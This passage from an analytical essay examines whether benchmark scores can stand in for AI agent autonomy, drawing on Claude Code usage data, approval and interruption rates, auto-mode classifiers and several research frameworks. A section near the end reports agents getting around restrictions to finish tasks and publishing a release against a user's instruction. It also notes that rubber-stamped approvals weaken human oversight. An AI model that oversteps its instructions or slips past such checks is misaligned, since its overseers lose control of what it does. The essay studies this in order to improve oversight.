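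The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, but most were high, with an average of 0.83. The prompts evidently didn't spread the agents evenly along the scale. This may be partly because every agent started with three broad goals and could add any number of tasks, which raises the initiative rate regardless of the prompt's instructions about consulting the user. Trumpler and colleagues acknowledge that prompts may not fully control autonomy and that the narrow range suggests the experiment wasn't very sensitive.

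More autonomous distributors had lower costs, while more autonomous retailers had higher ones. Autonomy had no statistically significant relationship with costs for the factory or the wholesaler. The researchers suggest that companies further from the customer benefit more from independent agents, but the experiment is weak evidence for this because the simulated user approved every request and offered no information. Consulting it could not have improved a decision the way consulting an experienced manager might. The results do fit the researchers' broader point that autonomy describes how decisions are made and doesn't guarantee that they are good.

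The score omits collaboration, where a person and an agent work on a task together. Trumpler and colleagues define it as a third kind of interaction but leave measuring it for later. An agent and a planner who wrote every order together might therefore get a high score if the agent had created the tasks and the log recorded no formal consultations.

### What an evaluator needs, and what researchers have tried

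The methods differ a great deal in the access they require.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Result | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels assigned from documents | Public information about the product | A level or range of levels | 30 deployed products, without testing their behaviour |
| Assisted evaluation | A working agent, a set of tasks, a helper and up to five rounds of testing | A level | No trial by Feng and colleagues; related experiments in *Magentic-UI* and *HAS-Bench* |
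| Code inspection | The agent's source code | Scores on five attributes | Ten AutoGen applications, without running them |
| TCR@k | Logs of the agent's actions and a rule for when a person must intervene | A completion rate for each value of k | Language-model agents on two benchmarks, with assumed approvals |
| Supply-chain autonomy score | A record of who created each task and when the agent consulted someone | Two rates and a combined score | Language-model agents in a simulated supply chain |

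An outsider assessing a commercial product may have to rely on documents, since most companies keep their code and logs private. A company that runs its own agents could calculate TCR@k or the two supply-chain rates from records it probably already has. Of the methods here, TCR@k has the best evidence, because Kolluri and colleagues ran several working agents repeatedly and showed that the measure distinguishes between agents with the same benchmark score. But it covers only one kind of involvement, so a company would also need to count the questions its agents ask.

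Researchers have applied some of these methods to real products and others to working agents, but they did not observe a deployed agent with its ordinary users in any of the trials. Doing so requires records of actual use, such as Anthropic's for Claude Code.

Even good records can overstate how much control people have. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a manager clicks "approve" without reading, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings indicate. Every method in the table could miss this. Managers are more likely to approve without reading when an agent asks too often, because they tire of the requests. The paper recommends checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests planting proposals that contain a significant error, and blocking the resulting action, to see whether the reviewer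 notices.

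## How people use Claude Code: a record of agents at work

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of deployed agents working with their ordinary users, a setting none of those trials had covered. It shows how much independence people gave their agents, how they took some of it back, and how often the agents stopped on their own.

### Whole sessions and single tool calls

One of the two sets of records Anthropic used comes from Claude Code, where the company can follow a whole session and see how long Claude worked, whether the user approved each action and who stopped the work. But these sessions are overwhelmingly programming, which is unusually easy to supervise because people can run and test the code.

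The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, the service through which other companies build agents on Anthropic's models. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work. Anthropic can't reliably link one call to the next, so it can't tell how long an agent ran or how often somebody stepped in. The sample also over-represents agents that make many calls. An agent that edits 200 files is 200 times as likely to appear as one that sends a single email.

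The researchers couldn't read customers' records for privacy reasons, so they had Claude sort the records into categories and checked its labels against internal data where they could. Anthropic was therefore using its own model to study its own product, and it had a commercial interest in finding that its agents should be given more freedom. The running times and permission settings are the most reliable results because they don't depend on Claude's labels.

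### How long Claude works before it stops

A turn begins when Claude starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. Nearly every percentile below the 99th changed little, so the growth was confined to the longest turns.

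Turn length rose smoothly across several model releases. Anthropic argues that if better models alone had caused the rise, turn length would have jumped with each launch. The company thinks users also came to trust Claude and gave it more ambitious tasks, while the product itself improved. That is plausible, but the smooth rise is weak evidence for it. A jump might not show up in the data if a better model finishes the same work sooner, which Anthropic acknowledges can happen, or if users need weeks to discover what a new model can do.

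The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because of new users, since the user base doubled by mid-February, and partly because people had gone back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Turn length evidently depends on who is using the product as well as on what the agent can do. It also depends on the user's computer, since an agent that waits 20 minutes for a slow test has a longer turn without making any more decisions.

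Running time is even harder to interpret when one person runs several agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and added up the running time of all the agents a person started in a day. The median OpenAI employee's total was 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently reached about 71 hours in an average day, which is possible only because their agents ran in parallel. In one week, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had at least five agents working at once at some point, too many for one person to watch every action. About two thirds of outside users never had more than one working at a time. OpenAI's staff aren't typical, because they have unlimited use of the tool and a lot of training.

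### Approving, watching and interrupting

By default, Claude Code users approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

People who trust an agent more can also stop it more often, because approving and interrupting are two ways of supervising the same work. Suppose Claude takes ten actions to fix a bug, and the fourth would change the wrong file. A user who is asked to approve every action can refuse the fourth without needing to interrupt. A user who has turned on automatic approval but is watching the screen lets the first three actions pass and catches the same mistake by stopping Claude at the fourth.

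The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, because they are averages over groups of users and don't show whether the people who turn approvals off are the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction. And some interruptions have little to do with mistakes. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone.

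The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The data on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study must have averaged about five a day. People who distrusted Claude probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions, so some of the apparent growth in trust may come from their departure.

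Approvals may involve less supervision than they appear to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. Most requests are for harmless commands, so the 97% alone doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether they are, Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew it was a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, much like the planted errors that *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends.

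Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and a programmer whose files were at risk might read more carefully.

Anthropic used these results to justify changing the product. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It stopped 89% of the commands in the test. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmations tire people out, but points out that the other 11% would still have gone through.

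Auto mode gives the agent more autonomy, since no person takes part in the check, and it may also make the agent safer. The February figures are also out of date, because users no longer have to turn on automatic checking. Even before that change, 25% of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

Reviewing the finished work has similar weaknesses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants worked with an agent on tasks whose solutions contained defects that a routine check might not expose, such as faulty logic for refunds. In 23 of 71 attempts, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" its solution. They were present throughout these attempts but didn't supervise the agent effectively.

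### When the agent stops to ask

Claude can limit its own autonomy by asking questions. In Anthropic's records, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When Claude stopped itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Nearly half of the stops were therefore about details missing from the request, a problem that SWE-bench Verified was meant to remove from its tasks.

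This is some evidence that Claude notices when it is unsure. It doesn't show that Claude asks at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that some questions may be unnecessary or result from features such as Plan Mode.

Independent records give a less favourable picture. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. It used only the Claude Code sessions to analyse turn length and stops, so that the results could be compared with Anthropic's study.

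| | Anthropic's records | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | About 4.5% |
| Turns in which Claude asks for clarification | More than users interrupt | About 3% |

Both sources show that most turns are short and a very few are long, but they differ on whether Claude asks more often than people interrupt. One possible reason is that SWE-chat seems to have counted uses of Claude Code's special tool for asking questions, which would miss a question written at the end of an ordinary reply. The users also differ. SWE-chat covers early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of its sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Anthropic's claim that Claude asks more often than users interrupt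 is uncertain until somebody applies one definition to both sets of records.

Programmers can let an agent finish every turn undisturbed and still direct it closely between turns, which counts of approvals and interruptions don't capture. In SWE-chat, the user's next message after roughly 46% of prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. That is about ten times the interruption rate, although the exact share is uncertain because a language model assigned the labels.

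People also tend to work out what they want as they go. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and instead refined their requests.

### Who decides what to build

Running time and interruption counts don't show who made the important choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run.

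On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

Claude also took more actions per prompt for users who knew more about the task, about five for those it rated as novices and 12 for those it rated as experts. Part of this gap arose because experts bring different work. After the researchers controlled for the kind and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions. Over four steps that comes to about 41%, compared with a raw difference of 140%. Even within the same model family, then,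 people who understood the task better got more independent work from each instruction. A benchmark that gives every agent the same instruction from the same author can't measure this difference.

These averages cover only sessions in which a person and Claude exchanged messages. Anthropic left out sessions that other programs start and run, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity. People are probably least involved in those sessions, so users may make a smaller share of the decisions across all use.

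### Agents in other kinds of work

For the public API sample, Claude rated each tool call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Anthropic then averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Routine checks of a computer system's health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. An agent can have a lot of autonomy in work that requires little capability, as in the health checks.

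About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit on the involvement visible in the records. When the researchers checked Claude's labels, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but sometimes saw involvement where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words without that person steering the agent, as when the agent moderates a message somebody wrote. At least 27% of the calls therefore had no visible human involvement, though some of those agents may still have been supervised, since a customer's staff could review the results in a system that Anthropic can't see.

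People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest goals and 67% for the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which may explain much of the difference.

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues at Berkeley and elsewhere interviewed 20 teams and analysed developers' survey answers about 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about how many steps their agent took before a person had to intervene, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

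In interviews, the teams said they restricted their agents to make them reliable. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set the order of the work in advance. One agent that prepared requests for insurance approval always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. It worked through each step by itself but couldn't change the sequence. Another agent investigated software faults and wrote reports for engineers, but had no power to alter the live system.

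Fifteen of the 20 teams evaluated their agents without a formal benchmark. They relied on user feedback, expert review and comparisons between versions in use, partly because their tasks were too specific for a public test. Public benchmark scores evidently had little effect on how much autonomy these teams gave their agents.

Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks. They finished collecting data in November 2025, so the figures may not describe agents built on today's models. A "step" can also mean different things in different products. The reasons the teams gave are likely to stay true for longer than the percentages.

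### Running time and time horizon

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but says that together they suggest a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

The comparison can't support that conclusion, because five hours is the time a person would need and 42 minutes is the time Claude ran. If Claude works five times as fast as a person, it does work in a 42-minute turn that would take a person three and a half hours. The apparent sevenfold gap then shrinks to a factor of about 1.4, and it nearly disappears if Claude works seven times as fast.

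METR's time horizons for 80% success are roughly a fifth as long as those for 50%, which would reduce five hours to about one. A user who wanted an 80% chance of success would then have been giving Claude too much work in a 42-minute turn. The median turn is short by any conversion, but that may only be because most requests are small.

A fairer comparison would express both sides in human working time. Johnston and colleagues come closer by having a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request to Codex. In December 2025, 2.1% of the individual users they sampled made at least one request that would take a person eight hours or more, and by May 2026, 25.6% did. For requests of an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

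Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so by spring a sizeable minority of users were at least occasionally asking for work near the limit of what the best agents could complete half the time. This weakens the idea that people are asking for far less than agents can do. The evidence is rough, because a model estimated how long the tasks would take a human, the sample covers 0.1% of individual accounts that had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and the figures count requests whether or not Codex fulfilled them.

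Anthropic's other evidence for an overhang comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The same thing would happen if people gave Claude more independence as it improved, so this doesn't show that Claude could have handled more independence than it had at any particular time.

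*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) offers a rival explanation for the limits people set. Drawing on findings by Pan and colleagues, it argues that developers restrict agents because current models aren't reliable enough for long unsupervised work. SWE-chat fits this explanation too, since users objected to nearly half of the agents' replies, which suggests they had reason to limit them. But both explanations could be right about different kinds of supervision.

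The case for an overhang is strongest for the approval of individual actions. Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and in auto mode a classifier checked actions in the user's place. Still, together with the testers' results, this suggests that people could stop approving every command without losing much safety, provided something else does the checking. It is not evidence that they could also leave the planning or the final review to the agent. Testing that would require randomly assigning similar work to different levels of supervision and comparing both the results and the harm.

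### When agents exceed their instructions

An agent with more freedom also has more chances to decide what its instructions permit. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed several cases in which its agents had exceeded their instructions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* describes models getting around restrictions to finish their assigned task, and says OpenAI paused one internal deployment to build new safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later described an incident in which its agents targeted a German wiki as a similar failure to follow human intentions. Other companies' models have done similar things. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's own safety reports. METR believes most of the 24 happened in real use.

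*V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents*, a forum post, gives an example of how instructions can conflict. A user tells an agent to prepare a software release but not to publish it, and the project's own release guide ends with the command to publish. The agent has to decide which instruction to follow, or ask. The user's restriction might be many steps back by the time the agent reaches that command, and OpenAI found that its model was worse at retaining instructions over long runs. If a grader checked only that the release was ready, an agent that published it would get the same score as one that stopped.

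## Whether a benchmark score can stand in for autonomy

Grading only the finished work doesn't show who made the decisions along the way. The table compares who makes those decisions in the main tests and, in the last row, in an ordinary Claude Code session.

| Test | Who sets the goal | Whom the agent can ask | Who grants permission | Consequences of a mistake | What the main score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
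| API-Bank | The student who wrote the dialogue | Nobody | Nobody | None, because the databases reset | Calls with the right effect and result |
| WebArena and OSWorld | The task's author | Nobody | Nobody | None outside the sandbox | Right answers and final states |
| GAIA | The question's author | Nobody | Nobody | Almost none, since the agent only looks things up | Right answers |
| SWE-bench | The person who reported the issue | Nobody | Nobody | None outside the container | Patches that pass every test |
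| τ-bench | A simulated customer | The customer | The customer, within the company's policy | None outside a simulated database | Correct final databases and answers |
| METR's time horizon | The task's author | Nobody | Nobody | None outside the test | The length of task completed half the time |
| SWE-CoWork | A handover note and simulated colleagues | 26 colleagues | Written instructions rule out some changes | None outside the simulated company | Tests passed and assignments completed |
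| Claude Code in use | The user | The user | The user, or a classifier in auto mode | Real changes to the user's files | Nothing, unless somebody reviews the work |

In every test, the author decides in advance who can approve what, and nobody changes this while the agent works, whereas a Claude Code user can change it at any moment. Mistakes in the tests also have no consequences in the outside world. In *TheAgentCompany*, for example, agents can message colleagues privately or in shared channels, but the researchers can reset all the company's websites afterwards.

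The tests differ most in whether the agent can consult anyone. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-INTERACT* that coding benchmarks typically provide complete requirements at the start and test whether the agent can implement them alone. Their benchmark reveals the requirements over several turns with a user. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) adds the need for permission. Several agents, each tied to a different owner, have to finish a job together with the information and authority divided among them. The benchmark keeps SWE-bench's test of whether the code is correct, but that test can't show whether an agent had the right person's consent, so a grader would have to check consent separately.

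### From three influences on autonomy to one score

The case against reading autonomy from a score is short:

1. An agent's autonomy in deployment depends on the model's behaviour, the product's settings and the user's choices.
2. A benchmark fixes the settings and the user's choices in advance, or leaves them out.
3. The same score is therefore compatible with many degrees of autonomy.

The first premise draws on Feng and colleagues, who treat autonomy as the developer's design decision. It also draws on Anthropic, which describes autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product" and concludes that tests before release can't fully characterise it.

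An agent's autonomy depends on its users as well as its developer, so an outside evaluator can't fully determine it from the agent's design, for instance by inspecting the code as Cihon and colleagues did. The most experienced Claude Code users turned on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users.

The table supports the second premise. τ-bench is a partial exception because it includes a customer and a policy, but every agent gets the same policy, so its score applies to only one arrangement.

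The conclusion also holds only if the settings and choices make a real difference. If every company supervised a given agent in much the same way, its score might still be a decent guide to its autonomy. An example from the oil company ExxonMobil shows how much supervision can vary. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate the company's AI systems on two scales, one for what a system can do (C1 to C5) and one for what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5).

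One of these systems repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When a user tells it to "find and fix data gaps", it locates them, diagnoses the cause and starts a repair. That puts it at C4, which would technically permit A4, where people set the goal but don't approve individual steps. ExxonMobil runs it at A3, where a supervisor approves consequential actions, because a bad repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. Zheng and colleagues say that A2, where the system would only recommend repairs and people would carry them out, would also be viable.

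The same abilities are thus compatible with at least three levels of autonomy. The researchers rated their own company's systems and do not report checking whether other reviewers would choose the same levels. However, the example only has to show that the company could choose how much autonomy to allow, which doesn't depend on the exact ratings.

A model's behaviour affects what happens during a benchmark, but a success rate leaves out most of that behaviour. On τ-bench, for example, an agent can skip every confirmation and still pass. This is a problem with success rates more than with benchmarks in general, since Kolluri and colleagues used a benchmark to count interventions and could tell apart two agents with equal success rates. Tabassi and colleagues recommend borrowing from fields such as psychology the idea of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is meant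 to capture. A success rate can have good construct validity as a measure of capability but not of autonomy.

### A definition that makes capability a form of autonomy

The first premise fails if "autonomy" means something else. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, by Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, measures an agent's autonomy as the highest complexity of task that it can complete from start to finish above a chosen success rate:

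Autonomy = max { k | SR(k) ≥ H }

Here k is a level of complexity, SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks at that level, and H is the threshold. Suppose an agent succeeds on 96% of one-step tasks, 91% of two-step, 84% of three-step, 71% of four-step and 52% of five-step tasks. Its autonomy is 3 with a threshold of 80%, 2 with a threshold of 90%, and 5 with a threshold of 50%.

The researchers count steps by grouping the low-level actions recorded in an agent's run, such as mouse clicks, into meaningful steps, such as adjusting the fonts of a presentation's titles. Small steps combine into larger ones, and a task's complexity is the number of smallest steps it contains. When a language model compared pairs of tasks from neighbouring levels, it judged the higher-level task more complex 82.6% of the time.

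Zora Wang and colleagues see human working time as a flawed measure because it depends on the person's ability as well as on the task. Counting steps avoids this problem, but it leaves out how much the steps depend on one another and how much the situation changes during the work, because the researchers couldn't estimate either reliably from task descriptions. A routine ten-step checklist would therefore count as more complex than a three-step proof that few people could write.

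The researchers applied their measure to available runs from the benchmarks they studied. Success rates fell sharply as complexity rose, even in software engineering, where agents did well and tasks were plentiful. Agents could handle more complex work in design. They were best at self-contained activities and worse at finding information or coordinating with others, particularly on simpler tasks. On the few coding benchmarks that allowed a fair comparison, the OpenHands harness outperformed SWE-agent, and Claude models outperformed GPT models, mostly at medium complexity.

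Outside computing, business and office work, most fields had few or no tasks with more than six steps, so the data can't show the limits of what agents can do in those fields. The runs also predate today's strongest models, so the general pattern is more likely to last than the particular performance levels.

Much of the disagreement with Feng and colleagues is over the meaning of "autonomy." Zora Wang and colleagues use the word for what they measure, which is the capacity for autonomous work. Both sides could agree, without using the word, that the agent in the example completes 84% of three-step tasks alone and that its user might still want to approve every step.

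People still disagree about whether this capacity is enough to decide how much supervision an agent needs. Zora Wang and colleagues offer their success curves as a guide to that decision. They recommend, for example, that a user who wants an 80% chance of success on a programming task split it into simpler, more reliable parts if the curve puts the chance below 80%. That is sensible, and a user could also set a higher threshold for riskier work.

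Agents with identical curves can fail in different ways. One might stop and ask for help whenever it gets stuck, while another hands in wrong work without comment. Both would fail 16% of three-step tasks, but only the second would need someone to check everything it produced.

### Capability as a limit on useful autonomy

One reply to the argument is that capability limits how much autonomy is worth giving, so a benchmark score is at least a guide to the maximum. *Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues, develops this idea. It rates AI systems by how well they perform, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and by whether their abilities are narrow or general. It also lists ways of dividing work between people and AI, and predicts how capable a system must be to "unlock" each one.

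| Autonomy level | Division of work | Capability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None needed |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI |
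| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does parts of the work | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

The fact that an AI system can operate at a given level of autonomy doesn't mean that anyone should use it at that level. Morris and colleagues point out that even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, a person might still drive to learn the skill, to take a driving test, or because the sensors have failed.

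They also suggest that levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the AI is good at certain other things, including knowing when to ask a person for help. Most of the benchmarks in the first table give the agent nobody to ask, so their scores could keep rising without showing whether an agent knows when to ask for help.

The limit also applies only to useful autonomy, since a company can leave even a poor agent unsupervised. For simple work, such as the routine health checks in Anthropic's records, that may be fine. The levels in the table are predictions, based on judgement, of which kinds of arrangement the researchers expected to succeed, and no benchmark score converts directly into a level.

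In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) separate autonomy from capability by rating agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is how much the agent can affect its environment, and what kind of environment that is. Goal complexity depends on factors such as how many subgoals the agent must set and balance, and generality is the range of tasks it can do.

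| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo can do only one thing but gets the same autonomy rating as Claude, and the self-driving car gets a higher rating although it does fewer kinds of work. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and both language models are long out of date. Still, the ratings show that autonomy doesn't have to increase with range of ability.

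Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite METR's work on task length when discussing goal complexity. On this view, a longer time horizon shows that a model can pursue more complex goals, but not how independently people let it pursue them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mix the two senses of "autonomy". They define it as a capacity, as Zora Wang does, but their levels also describe what a person has to do. At level 3, for example, the agent does most tasks independently but relies on a person's input for critical decisions. They also say that an agent's ratings can change substantially with its tools and deployment, so they would not expect a model to have one permanent level.

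Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that an agent can gain autonomy only if oversight becomes weaker or less frequent. Morris and colleagues seem to disagree, since they endorse the view that a high level of automation can coexist with a high level of human control. Both can be right if control includes decisions made beforehand. For example, a passenger who chooses a driverless car's destination and route has a good deal of control over the trip but does very little during it.

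### Trust in more capable agents

A score might also predict autonomy without measuring it, because people may give better agents more freedom. Tabassi and colleagues would call this a question of predictive validity, or whether a measure forecasts what happens in the real world.

There is some evidence that people trust an agent more as it becomes more capable. As Claude Code succeeded more often at the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, they intervened less often. A company that switched to a much better model would probably supervise it less, at least after a while.

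But other things affect supervision too. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026, agents gained autonomy without any change in their benchmark scores. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed didn't use a formal benchmark to evaluate their agents. Supervision also depends on how easy the work is to check. Checking an answer in law, medicine or finance can take more effort than testing code, so Anthropic expects that people in fields like these may be slower to stop approving each action, even with the same model.

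A researcher could test how well benchmark scores predict autonomy by comparing many models across many products, recording each model's score and how often people approved, corrected or interrupted the model. The comparison would have to account for differences in default settings and in the work being done. Anthropic's study couldn't do this because it covered only one company's models. Until someone makes this comparison, it is reasonable to expect better agents to get more autonomy on average, but not to infer a particular agent's autonomy from its score.

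### Unaided performance and the worst case

The case for using a benchmark score to stand in for autonomy is strongest in safety evaluation. The objection that autonomy depends on settings and user choices does not apply to METR's scenario of a stolen model or to OpenAI's former "Model autonomy" category, because evaluators in those cases want to know how capable the model is of working autonomously.

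Unaided performance can be the wrong thing to measure. Feng and colleagues noted in 2025 that safety policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously as a threshold for risk. In their example, two agents try to earn money. One succeeds alone, while the other succeeds only if a user gives a simple approval. A test without a user would rate the first as more dangerous, although anyone willing to click "approve" could get the same result from the second.

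A thief or fraudster using an agent would presumably be willing to help it, so an evaluator concerned with misuse should measure what the agent can do with as much help as a malicious user could easily provide. Unaided performance is a better measure when the concern is an agent acting against everyone's wishes, though even then the agent might trick or pay people to help.

The success threshold should also be lower when assessing danger than when assessing usefulness. The agent in the earlier example completes 52% of five-step tasks, which is too unreliable for most employers. But a criminal who could make three independent attempts at such a task would have a 1 − 0.48³, or about 89%, chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who used an 80% threshold would report that the agent could handle only three-step tasks, which would understate the danger.

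The damage an agent can do also depends on what it can reach. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, an agent with a moderate ability to change its surroundings has an efficacy of 2 in a simulation, 3 if it can affect the world only through people, and 4 if it acts directly on physical objects. They call the scale a starting point and expect others to refine it. A benchmark leaves out what the agent can reach, even though the same skill can be harmless in a copy of a website and dangerous in a factory's control system.

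### The narrow range of work behind the scores

A score is also little evidence of how an agent would do at kinds of work the benchmark doesn't include. Zora Wang and colleagues compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, to the American labour market. They used a language model to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to fields of work and skills in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. On a sample of 90 tasks, the model and two human reviewers agreed about 90% of the time.

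The benchmark tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American jobs. Other fields involve a lot of computer work but appear in few benchmarks. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounted for 0.3%.

SWE-bench covered three of O\*NET's 23 job families, and all 43 benchmarks together covered 13. These counts are generous, because a benchmark needs only one matching task to count as covering a family.

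The benchmarks also concentrated on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the researchers weight each skill by its importance in each job. They tested very little interaction with other people, although most jobs require it. The sample may exaggerate this gap because it leaves out τ-bench and predates SWE-CoWork.

Benchmarks match how agents are currently used better than they match the labour market. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's public API sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The sample is biased towards agents that make many calls, but a programming benchmark is still clearly relevant to a large share of what agents now do.

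The gap between benchmark scores and autonomy matters more as agents move into fields beyond programming. Zora Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders favour work that is easy to specify and check. Such work is also easier to supervise. Most existing scores would therefore be little help to a law firm deciding whether a lawyer must read everything an agent writes. The agent's mistakes would also be harder for the firm to spot than a failed test is for a programmer.

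### Comparing models, setting thresholds and choosing supervision

On all these views, scores can be used to compare models if the tasks, harness and budget are the same. The curves that Zora Wang and colleagues draw are more informative than one overall percentage, because two models with the same average can start to fail at different levels of complexity. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, comparing scores mainly shows differences in goal complexity and, if the tasks are varied enough, generality. For Feng and colleagues, the comparison doesn't show which product will act more independently, since a developer might put the weaker model in the more autonomous product.

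The definition Zora Wang and colleagues use is a good starting point for safety thresholds, with a low success threshold and help available where misuse is the concern. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would also consider the agent's efficacy. Morris and colleagues would consider how people will use the system, because they think each level of autonomy introduces its own risks. They lean towards including dangerous abilities in benchmarks, as long as the tests run in a sandbox, but warn that malicious developers could use a public test to improve those abilities.

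The views differ most on supervision. Zora Wang and colleagues would start with the agent's success rate, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would start with how independently it acts. An agent that performs a single automated task might need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one might need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. This can be reconciled with their claim that autonomy requires less oversight if people direct fewer of the agent's steps and put more effort into watching for trouble.

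Zheng and colleagues have the most practical procedure. A company first assesses what its system can do, which sets the highest level of autonomy it will consider. It then asks whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and moves down a level at a time until it is. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where a person starts every task and corrects any errors, the company has to redesign the system. A benchmark score could help with the first step but not the rest. Tabassi and colleagues would add controlled pilots with real users and continued monitoring after release, since an agent's behaviour can change when its users or surroundings do.

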